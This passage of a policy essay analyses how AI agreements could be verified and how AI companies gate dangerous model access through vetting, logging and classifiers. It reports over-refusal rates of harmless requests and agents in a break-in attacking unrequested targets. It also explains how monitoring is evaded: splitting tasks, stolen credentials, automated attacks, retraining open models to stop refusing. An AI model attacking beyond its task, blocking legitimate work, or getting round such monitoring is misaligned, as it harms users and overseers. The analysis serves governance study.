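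A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how much detection a deal needs. Country B can secretly try to build a weapon. Each attempt costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, and success is worth G more to B than a return to the arms race. Keeping the deal is worth 20 more to B than that arms race. B loses the 20 if the weapon appears, or if country A detects an attempt that failed, which happens with probability t. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B keeps the deal if

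20 × (0.1 + 0.9t) ≥ 0.1G − 1.

A has to detect about 11 percent of failed attempts if G is 50, and 67 percent if G is 150. If G is above 210, B would cheat even if detection were certain, because a small chance of the prize is worth more than everything the deal offers.

Suppose G is 150 and A's satellites and spies detect only 30 percent of violations. Inspectors could raise that to 80 percent and make the deal work. But if they also exposed B's weaknesses, A might do better by attacking than by complying. B would expect this and refuse to let the inspectors in.

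Coe and Vaynman trace the trade-off through three episodes that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits would have required, fearing they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the construction of the largest warships, which governments could verify by spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

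Other scholars blame domestic politics, or governments that prefer superiority to equality. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because the inspections on offer are too weak to reassure anyone, and that even a government bent on superiority should want to achieve it at the lowest cost. The reply is less convincing when a government expects to win the race outright (a very large G in the example).

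### What treaties did about activities that were hard to check

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and didn't come from the science. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left underground tests legal.

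The negotiators thus permitted what they couldn't detect and banned the rest, the reverse of "permit only what you can verify." Applying that principle requires someone who can withhold permission, and no one has that authority over two superpowers.

The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans biological weapons but has no standing system of inspection. The ban depends on purpose, which is hard to observe, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Governments tried to add inspections but gave up in 2001, after disputes that Daley says were partly about commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The Soviet Union secretly kept a large weapons program for years after joining the convention.

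The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to a conditional permission. It bans the weapons but lets factories make chemicals that have both military and industrial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but can also be made into mustard gas. A country whose factories make more than a set amount of such a chemical has to declare the quantity and admit international inspectors, who can check it against what they find.

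Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain such differences by two properties of a technology. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector would see. They examined 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves.

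| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with limited access for inspectors |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: deals with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no deals |

They call the last combination the "dead zone," because a deal needs inspections too intrusive for either side to accept. The software side of AI seems to belong there. Daley places large training clusters in between. A cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but the same chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons research. A monitor who checked whether one training run stayed below a limit could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and how its best lab works.

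*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. They did the sorting at a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight, which made this the largest group. In the others, the parties consult each other, report on themselves or admit an independent verifier. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

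Governments may still have monitored compliance with the agreements in the 40 percent figure, since an agreement without inspectors may cover weapons that satellites can count, as many Cold War deals did. The database also includes only agreements that governments reached. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments usually reach no agreement on a weapon that nobody can monitor, so the database leaves out those cases.

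### A ban above one threshold and monitoring below it

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty sorts training runs by size.

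| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No restriction |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in several current laws. A run of that size takes about 320 of the chips assumed in the chip export example, running for 90 days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, took about four times as much computing. The draft restricts new training, so people could keep using existing models.

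Coalition governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen chips like those in the example would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit helps enforce the ban fairly well. It is much less effective for the approval rule, because the same chips could pass 10²² operations unmonitored in about 18 days.

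Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the chips. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its chip industry, which would give others plenty of time to respond. If the chips survive, the country could start training soon after expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because the chips can also run existing models, for example in medicine or customer service. Inspectors can let the chips stay on if they can tell this work from training. Better controls inside the chips would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

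For chips, the draft comes close to "permit only what you can verify." *How to Catch a GPU* describes a fallback in which inspectors switch off any chip that monitoring can't provide assurance about and keep checking that it stays off. Better monitoring would therefore leave more chips running.

The draft also bans some research, and that ban is much harder to verify. Without it, better methods would keep reducing the computing needed to train an AI with a given ability. If the amount fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would, in four years, take only four of the example's chips running for 90 days. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven on its own. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be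 wrong even if it were possible. They would instead prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. But a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, so governments mostly can't check whether people are following a rule on research. After a few years, a limit on computing would depend on such a rule, even though the limit appeals to governments because they can check compliance with it.

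Scher and colleagues admit that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies." The drawbacks they list for this one include lost benefits, leaked secrets, the end of America's lead and new powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They also say that the political will doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages. Their case rests on the size of the harm. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and extinction is so large a harm that the benefits hardly count in the threshold formula. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 may find the treaty's drawbacks too great. Even someone who accepts their estimate could oppose the treaty if a secret project seemed likely to continue despite it, since the least cautious government might then build superintelligence alone.

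### Six ways to check what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four questions. Did each declared model come from the declared training? Does each model have the properties the rule requires? Did the known data centers run anything their owners didn't declare? Does anyone have hidden data centers?

Enforcing a rule that companies must test large models before release would require answers to all four questions. A rule against owning a large cluster would require only the last, because the cluster itself would be the breach. Blunter rules need fewer checks, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, but this one would also end all the harmless work done on large clusters. Baker and colleagues believe this is already happening on a smaller scale, with the shortage of verification encouraging sweeping controls on chip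 exports that hit harmless buyers along with military ones. They also blame the shortage for weaker safety standards, since no country wants to restrain itself while a rival might not. They assert both effects in their introduction without testing either, but both fit a model in which weak monitoring can lead to a ban or to no rule.

They then describe six layers of verification. Each could provide assurance on its own if fully developed, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

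1. **Security features in the chips.** The chip keeps traces of what it has run, and a verifier analyzes them without seeing the company's secrets. This gives the most detailed view, but the verifier has to trust whoever made the chip, and owners may have to replace older ones.
2. **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have inspected intercept the data passing between chips and look for differences from the declared work.
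3. **Power meters and other sensors.** These estimate how much work the site did in total. A separate, trusted cluster then repeats samples of the declared work to see whether the declarations are true and add up to that total.
4. **Whistleblower programs.** Employees get protection and a confidential way to report a breach.
5. **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff separately and look for inconsistencies.
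6. **Intelligence work.** Each country uses its own spies, intercepted messages and other sources.

The third layer relies on accounting for how a site's chips were used. Suppose a site has 1,000 of the example's chips, which provide 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. At full speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 280,000 chip-hours, or 13 percent of the total. Inspectors who can account for more than 87 percent of the site's chip-hours can rule out such a run there. At a site with 10,000 chips, they would have to account for almost 99 percent. A cheater could also split one run across several sites and hide part of it in the unexplained hours at each.

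Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that it would be difficult to verify that known chips aren't taking part in a large training run. Checking by repeating a sample of the chips' work would require a data center that both sides trust not to leak that work, and none exists. They find a cruder method promising, which is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with each other. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. An operator could connect 128 chips to each other at full speed but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could then serve customers but not join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not read any code.

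The available methods differ greatly in readiness.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Usable now, if the host country admits them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any breach that enough people know about | Usable now, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| Satellite images | Large hidden sites exist | In use |
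| Slow links between groups of chips | The chips can't efficiently join a large run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Network taps, power meters and repeated samples | The declared work is the real work | Needs more research |
| Records kept by the chips | The declared work is the real work | Some features are on sale, but a state could probably defeat them |

Location checks by signal timing, which the Chip Security Act might require, belong with the last group if the cheating party is a government that could extract a chip's secret key. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still expected that people could get around the technical layers, and in September 2026 a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called the science of verification "nascent." Governments that wanted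 an agreement soon would have to rely more on people than on devices, and those people would need access to the sites.

Better devices might not remove the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Daley warns that software good enough to spot a forbidden training run in a stream of records can also infer a lab's schedule and weaknesses from them. A country that fears this will provide less data, its rival will be less certain of compliance, and domestic opponents of the deal will demand more access. Daley suggests that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected country be able to confirm what information left the site. It is still a conjecture that anyone can do this for AI against a determined government.

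Opponents of a deal can also exploit real doubts about verification. During the test ban debates, opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but hard to do, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. In domestic regulation, a demand for perfect verification can help people who want a ban, but in treaty negotiations it helps people who want no limit.

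### How small a site can be before nobody finds it

All of these checks require knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the task into three parts: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. It then examines how well each part would work as dangerous training runs come to require fewer chips.

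Monitoring fails first at finding hidden chips. Known chips should remain possible to monitor, since inspectors watch each one and can cut a site's power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory those chips need.

A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or other heavy equipment that looks unusual for a building of that size. In one test, a program that classified sites from satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and none below. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

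Four of the eight proposals the paper compares would forbid training above a specified size. The chip numbers below are again based on the example's chips and 90 days.

| Proposed ban on runs above | Number of proposals | Chips needed | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 2 | 320,000 | Yes, unless the owner hides it very well |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 | 3,200 | Probably not |
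| 10²⁴ operations | 1, by Scher and colleagues | 320 | No, they would fit in four containers |

The strictest limit would therefore be the hardest to enforce against hidden chips. A higher limit would help only for a while, because at the same rate of progress, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take about 12,000 chips in three years, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect.

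Researchers have used sales records to trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and could probably trace many of the rest. The paper estimates that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. A million of the example's chips in one place could reach three times even a limit of 10²⁷ in 90 days. Hiding that many together would be extremely difficult, but the paper concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

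The 10,000-chip figure is a rough estimate from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do much better. The paper also covers only specialized AI chips and does not settle how the United States would confirm that China was enforcing the rules at home. But finding hidden chips would probably get harder with delay. A coalition that tracked every new chip would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, and each year without tracking adds to the number it would have to find.

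### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Heads of the leading AI companies themselves began asking for a slower pace in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons: AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed giving companies time to make their models safer without halting training. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12.

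Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would admit independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Verification depends mainly on the evaluators, who would examine training as it happens, report incidents and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the arrangement, and OpenAI followed.

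Such evaluators could notice things that a count of chips would miss. If AI systems find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the discovery crosses no threshold and requires no new building, but someone who reads the company's internal messages might learn of it the same day. Evaluators would be of little use in finding a secret project elsewhere. They would also need a definition of "too fast." In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht points out that the industry hasn't agreed on one. The term could refer to what models can do, to how a company divides its computing power, or to how it splits resources between current products and new systems. An evaluator could read the division of computing power from a cluster's records, while a limit on what models can do would lead to arguments about tests.

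Critics doubted that the companies should be in charge of a limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in the lead has an interest in a rule that slows everyone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. Leicht adds that if one major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain, and that the government might use antitrust law against companies that coordinated. Some employees wanted better tools before relying on promises, and nearly 1,400 people at leading AI companies signed a call for the means to pace automated AI research deliberately.

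Governments mostly declined. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering," though Singer expects this could change if Chinese companies see similar dangers in their own models. Soares reports that a European Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

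By November, evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that American law require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. One reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a concern that would carry less weight if each side could see that the other had stopped. The other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would apply even with perfect verification. Scher and colleagues reject the claim that companies can build it safely, so better monitoring alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

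Placing evaluators inside companies is also an unlikely model for a deal between the United States and China. These evaluators are useful because they learn almost everything about a company, but for the same reason neither government would want the other's experts in its best lab. Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which each country declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but neither has to stop. Even under this bargain, undeclared runs would have to be detected quickly, because finding one after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning. The two governments have so far taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could pass on a warning within minutes, but each side would still decide what to report.

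## Restricted models, identity checks and usage logs

Amodei's evaluators would watch companies train models, but the companies themselves decide who may use a finished model's most dangerous abilities. The best models of 2026 can find serious software flaws that nobody had noticed, which could help a bank's security team repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer the public a restricted service and let users they have checked do more. This is a private form of conditional permission, in which the company writes the conditions, approves the applicants and looks for breaches.

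### Who gets wider access

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved users. At the June 2026 launch, Fable could block a risky question and pass it to an older model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

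OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and rated it "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Security professionals who need more than the public version can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* or to Daybreak, the equivalent at OpenAI.

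| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, with up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits (working methods of using a flaw) |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, with up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
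| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Analyzing malware, reviewing code, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized tests, with access to specialized hacking models |

Anthropic forbids some activities at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

The checks become stricter as access widens. An individual who wants Defense Access shows Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without industry accreditation that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up in a public registry to a screenshot, so it can verify some of this independently. For other conditions, it relies on the applicant's word.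 Organizations attest to their own security controls, and an in-house red team confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

OpenAI also requires individuals to pass a government ID check and protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The looser settings are off until an approved user turns them on. OpenAI bans resale and any use for outside customers. Anthropic lets approved firms use its model for clients if it has also approved the service, but the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

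Approval makes a large difference to defenders. OpenAI tested Astra on requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to find out whether a flaw matters. Astra completed 2.4 percent of the requests with the default settings and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Even with Blue, it fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced requests. OpenAI now reserves Astra's looser settings for organizations approved for Red.

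A refusal can therefore seriously harm a legitimate tester, and the company has wide discretion. Anthropic's listed reasons for turning down an organization include that it can't confirm who the organization is, that the organization's customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies, and that somebody could compel the organization to hand over access. Anthropic can also withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may try again after seven days, but the program offers no appeal to anyone outside the company.

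In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes getting Anthropic's approval instantly and then being refused by OpenAI, even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been a software fault. Even so, a state licensing board would normally have to give reasons for a refusal and answer to a court.

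### What happens to a request

Suppose an approved tester asks a model to help break into a payroll system. Model-side logging can lead to a penalty for that request through several steps, which differ somewhat between the two companies.

1. The company records the request and the answer. The abuse-monitoring logs that OpenAI keeps for business software may also include the results of automatic checks.
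2. Software looks for signs of misuse. For Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or dangerous biology, and a slower model reads those and blocks the ones that break the rules. Other detectors follow patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause the answer for a closer check.
3. A person may read what the software flagged. By default no Anthropic employee can open retained business conversations. A flag can open one to a small group of approved reviewers, and a tamper-proof log records each time they look, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.
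4. The company acts on the account. In its instructions for developers, OpenAI describes an error message and a warning email, followed by loss of access if the risky requests continue, usually for seven days. With Astra it can also apply stricter settings, or suspend or ban the account.
5. The company deletes the record. Both normally do so after 30 days, but they keep some material longer, for example when the law requires it.
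6. In some cases the company tells the authorities. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for review even if the customer has an agreement that it will store nothing. There appears to be no equally general duty to report a customer who seems to be planning a break-in.

The fourth step is harder when a business serves thousands of people through one account. The business can attach a separate code to each person's requests so that OpenAI can block one person instead of everyone. But OpenAI can't currently unblock a code, so a false alarm could permanently shut out an innocent user.

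The short retention period matters most to investigators. If a hospital discovers in March that somebody broke into its records in January, the company will probably have deleted any requests that its software didn't flag at the time, and a court order can't recover them.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act will require logs to be kept longer, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their working lives, in enough detail to help people recognize risks and monitor the system's operation after it goes on sale. Both the provider (Article 19) and the organization using the system (Article 26) must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A national authority can demand access to the provider's logs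 if it gives its reasons.

For remote face recognition, the Act requires the log to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who verified the result. New Orleans council members would have learned far more from such a log than from the reports they received, if it had covered Project NOLA's system.

These duties are among the postponed high-risk conditions, and they depend on what a system is for. A general-purpose model that a security firm uses to look for software flaws would not normally count as high-risk, so Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their 30-day periods. Even for high-risk systems, "events" need not mean the full text of every request, so an authority might receive a complete log that lacks the text it needs.

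### How many harmless users get flagged

The companies publish some figures on how well their safeguards separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Test | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% refused |
| SecureBio's biology test, GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% refused |
| OpenAI's own biology test, Astra without its outer filters | 99.8% of the most severe | 2.2% refused |
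| Anthropic's hacking test, Fable 5, no attempt at evasion | 100% | Not measured in this test |
| Anthropic's automated attacks on Fable 5, up to 400 turns | 94.6% | Not measured in this test |

SecureBio, an outside organization, found that Astra refused more of the harmful requests than its predecessor, but also refused nearly five times as many of the harmless ones. SC Media reports the two Fable results. Anthropic cautioned that the tasks in the automated attacks were mostly simple and unlike real hacking, and said it hadn't yet seen a successful evasion on more complex, realistic tasks.

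Fable 5's safeguards took effect in under 5 percent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes the cases in which they were right, so it is only an upper limit on how often they wrongly affected ordinary use. Anthropic says the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, made fewer mistakes but still blocked some harmless work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise warned that the company's checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

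A small error rate can produce many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a million people each make one request to a model in a month, and 100 of them are planning something harmful. If the safeguards perform as Astra's did in SecureBio's test, they stop 83 of the 100, along with 4.7 percent of the other 999,900, or about 47,000 people. About one in 570 of the people stopped had a harmful purpose.

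The example exaggerates the problem for ordinary users, most of whom never ask about dangerous biology. But violations can be rare. OpenAI once estimated that 99.9534 percent of an earlier model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, or all but about one in 2,100.

A second automated check can greatly reduce the number of cases that human reviewers must read. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a fast classifier flags 95 of the 100 harmful users and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, about 50,000 people. A slower model then examines everyone flagged, keeping 90 percent of the harmful users and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Human reviewers receive about 1,085 cases, of which 85 or 86 are harmful users, or one in 13. At 20 minutes per case, one reviewer could read them all in nine weeks, compared with about eight years without the second check.

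Using two checks works only if they make different mistakes. If the same alarming words trigger both, the second will remove few of the first one's false alarms. The second check can also be quite unreliable. In a 2025 test, OpenAI's internal model for such judgments matched the correct labels for all policies at once in only 52.2 percent of cases, though that is a much stricter test than deciding whether one request is dangerous.

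Nearly everyone on an approved red team asks for exploits, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing from such a request. A test differs from a crime in whether the system's owner agreed to it, and the log doesn't show that, just as an image generator's log doesn't show whether the person in a photo consented. Because the company knows who the tester is, a reviewer could ask for the signed authorization and call the owner, though this is slow. Vetting therefore improves the company's ability to enforce its rules more than its ability to recognize misuse in the text.

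### Misuse that no single log shows

An attacker can divide a job into parts that each look harmless. OpenAI says that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole. Anthropic gave the same reason for introducing its 30-day rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking each conversation separately and then discarding it isn't enough, because Anthropic's systems need to compare records over time and between accounts.

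A company that compares a user's records across its own accounts can't see what that person asked another company's model. Anthropic and OpenAI could warn each other about suspicious accounts, but a mistaken warning could then lock an honest researcher out of both services.

A log also shows which account was used, but not necessarily who used it. Thieves steal passwords, and a customer could sell access despite a ban on resale. In either case, the company has checked the identity of someone other than the actual user. Resellers create the same weakness in the chip rules' customer checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its vetting won't prevent all misuse.

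Anthropic says some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such use is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behavior. An identity check when an account is opened doesn't prevent its credentials from being stolen or sold later, so the company has to notice when somebody else is using the account.

### Who should hold the records

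The main objection to logging is that it exposes everybody's work to catch a few people. Requests that businesses send to a model can contain medical records, legal advice and unpublished accounts. Forrester warned that Anthropic's 30-day rule brought "safety monitoring" close to "potential government visibility", since an authority can demand whatever a company has stored.

Many large customers had paid for services under which the provider stored nothing. When Anthropic ended that option for its strongest models in June 2026, businesses complained, in some cases because of European data protection law. By September, Anthropic had announced a replacement and exempted eligible customers until it was ready, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)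 reports that OpenAI promoted its own alternative as a way to serve businesses without keeping their data.

Both replacements let the AI company's software analyze the records without giving the company the right to read them. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software searches them for patterns of misuse and sends any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also searches related conversations automatically. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but not what anyone wrote, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It can penalize the account on that basis, and a customer who appeals can choose to share the content.

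These designs address much of the privacy objection, and short retention addresses some of the rest. They work best when the customer is honest and the danger is a thief or a rogue employee. A bank has good reason to act on a flag about a stolen password, but a flag sent to a criminal group posing as a security firm would warn the group that something had been detected. OpenAI's version handles this case better because OpenAI receives at least a category and can cut off the account, though it can't read the evidence to check whether the flag was right.

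Independent custody would go further. A body separate from both the company and the customer could hold encrypted logs for six months and release an account's records on a court order. Investigators could examine a January attack in March, and neither party could secretly destroy the evidence. But a single store of private requests from thousands of businesses would be an extremely attractive target for the attackers it was meant to catch.

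The companies' treatment of logging is some of the clearest evidence for the descriptive claim that permission depends on the capacity to monitor, although the companies aren't governments. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that resells AI models, can't yet support human review of flagged conversations. Anthropic therefore doesn't offer its vetting program to most Bedrock customers, but it plans to admit more once its new safeguards are available.

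Organizations exempt from data retention are an exception. They can join the program on Bedrock and elsewhere with nothing stored, so some of the least monitored customers can use some of the least restricted models. Anthropic may consider these customers trustworthy for other reasons, or it may not want to lose them.

### Whether a regulator can inspect the companies

No regulator appears to have a routine right to examine these programs' approvals, refusals or logs. The US government comes closest, because it and Anthropic jointly review applications for Specialized Access. These reviews give the government a say in who gets the widest access, but don't show how people use it afterwards.

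Governments can also restrict the models themselves without seeing how people use them. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the US Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 that also affected foreign nationals working at American AI companies. Nationality is much easier to check than purpose, so the requirement resembles the blunt rules in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. By the fall Anthropic was offering Fable to all its commercial customers.

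The EU's AI Office could demand documents about the programs but would have little independent evidence to check them against. Outside auditors could supply some if the companies gave them enough access.

A regulator could find out a good deal without reading any customer's conversations:

- It could send a few hundred prepared requests from ordinary accounts and count how many harmful ones get through and how many harmless ones don't.
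- It could apply to the programs with deliberately weak credentials to see whether the companies notice.
- It could take a random sample of approvals and refusals and ask the company to justify them.

The first two resemble the test purchases that inspectors use to catch shops selling alcohol to children. An agency would need the companies' agreement or a legal exemption, because sending such requests could break the companies' terms of use.

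Some outside inspection seems necessary because the companies' incentives conflict. A company's reputation suffers if a criminal uses its model to shut down a hospital, but it loses customers if its checks are intrusive. Anthropic changed its retention rule within three months of imposing it, after customers objected. The change may well have been an improvement, but the customers subject to the rule had persuaded the company to alter it, and nobody represented the potential victims.

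### Open-weight models

None of these controls apply to open-weight models, because users need no account and anyone with modest skills can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests. Hosting platforms may know who downloaded a model, but not what that person did with it.

The difficulty of monitoring open-weight models is a reason to restrict them. If a model can find flaws in a power grid's software and nobody can see who is using it, its developer can hardly enforce conditions on its use. The developer also can't recall the copies if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, whereas Anthropic can turn off a misused account the same day. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend caution with this kind of irreversible adoption. Open models also weaken the checks on closed ones, because an attacker whom Anthropic rejects can use an open model instead.

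Open weights also have benefits that hosted models can't easily match. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, so no AI company sees its patients' records. Researchers can study the model's internal workings without asking permission. If both companies refuse a defender, perhaps because of the country she works in, she can still use an open model, and no foreign company or government can switch it off. Open models can also be cheap to use, which helps small firms as well as attackers.

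The earlier formula helps to locate the disagreement. If monitoring prevents essentially none of the misuse (d = 0), releasing a model is better than restricting it only when

v > H(1 − L).

Release is worthwhile when v > (1 − L)H, where v is the benefit of release, H is the harm from unchecked misuse, and L is the share of that harm that would occur despite the restriction. If attackers could do 60 percent of the damage with models already in circulation, the benefit must exceed 40 percent of the harm. If they could do 95 percent, it need only exceed 5 percent of the harm.

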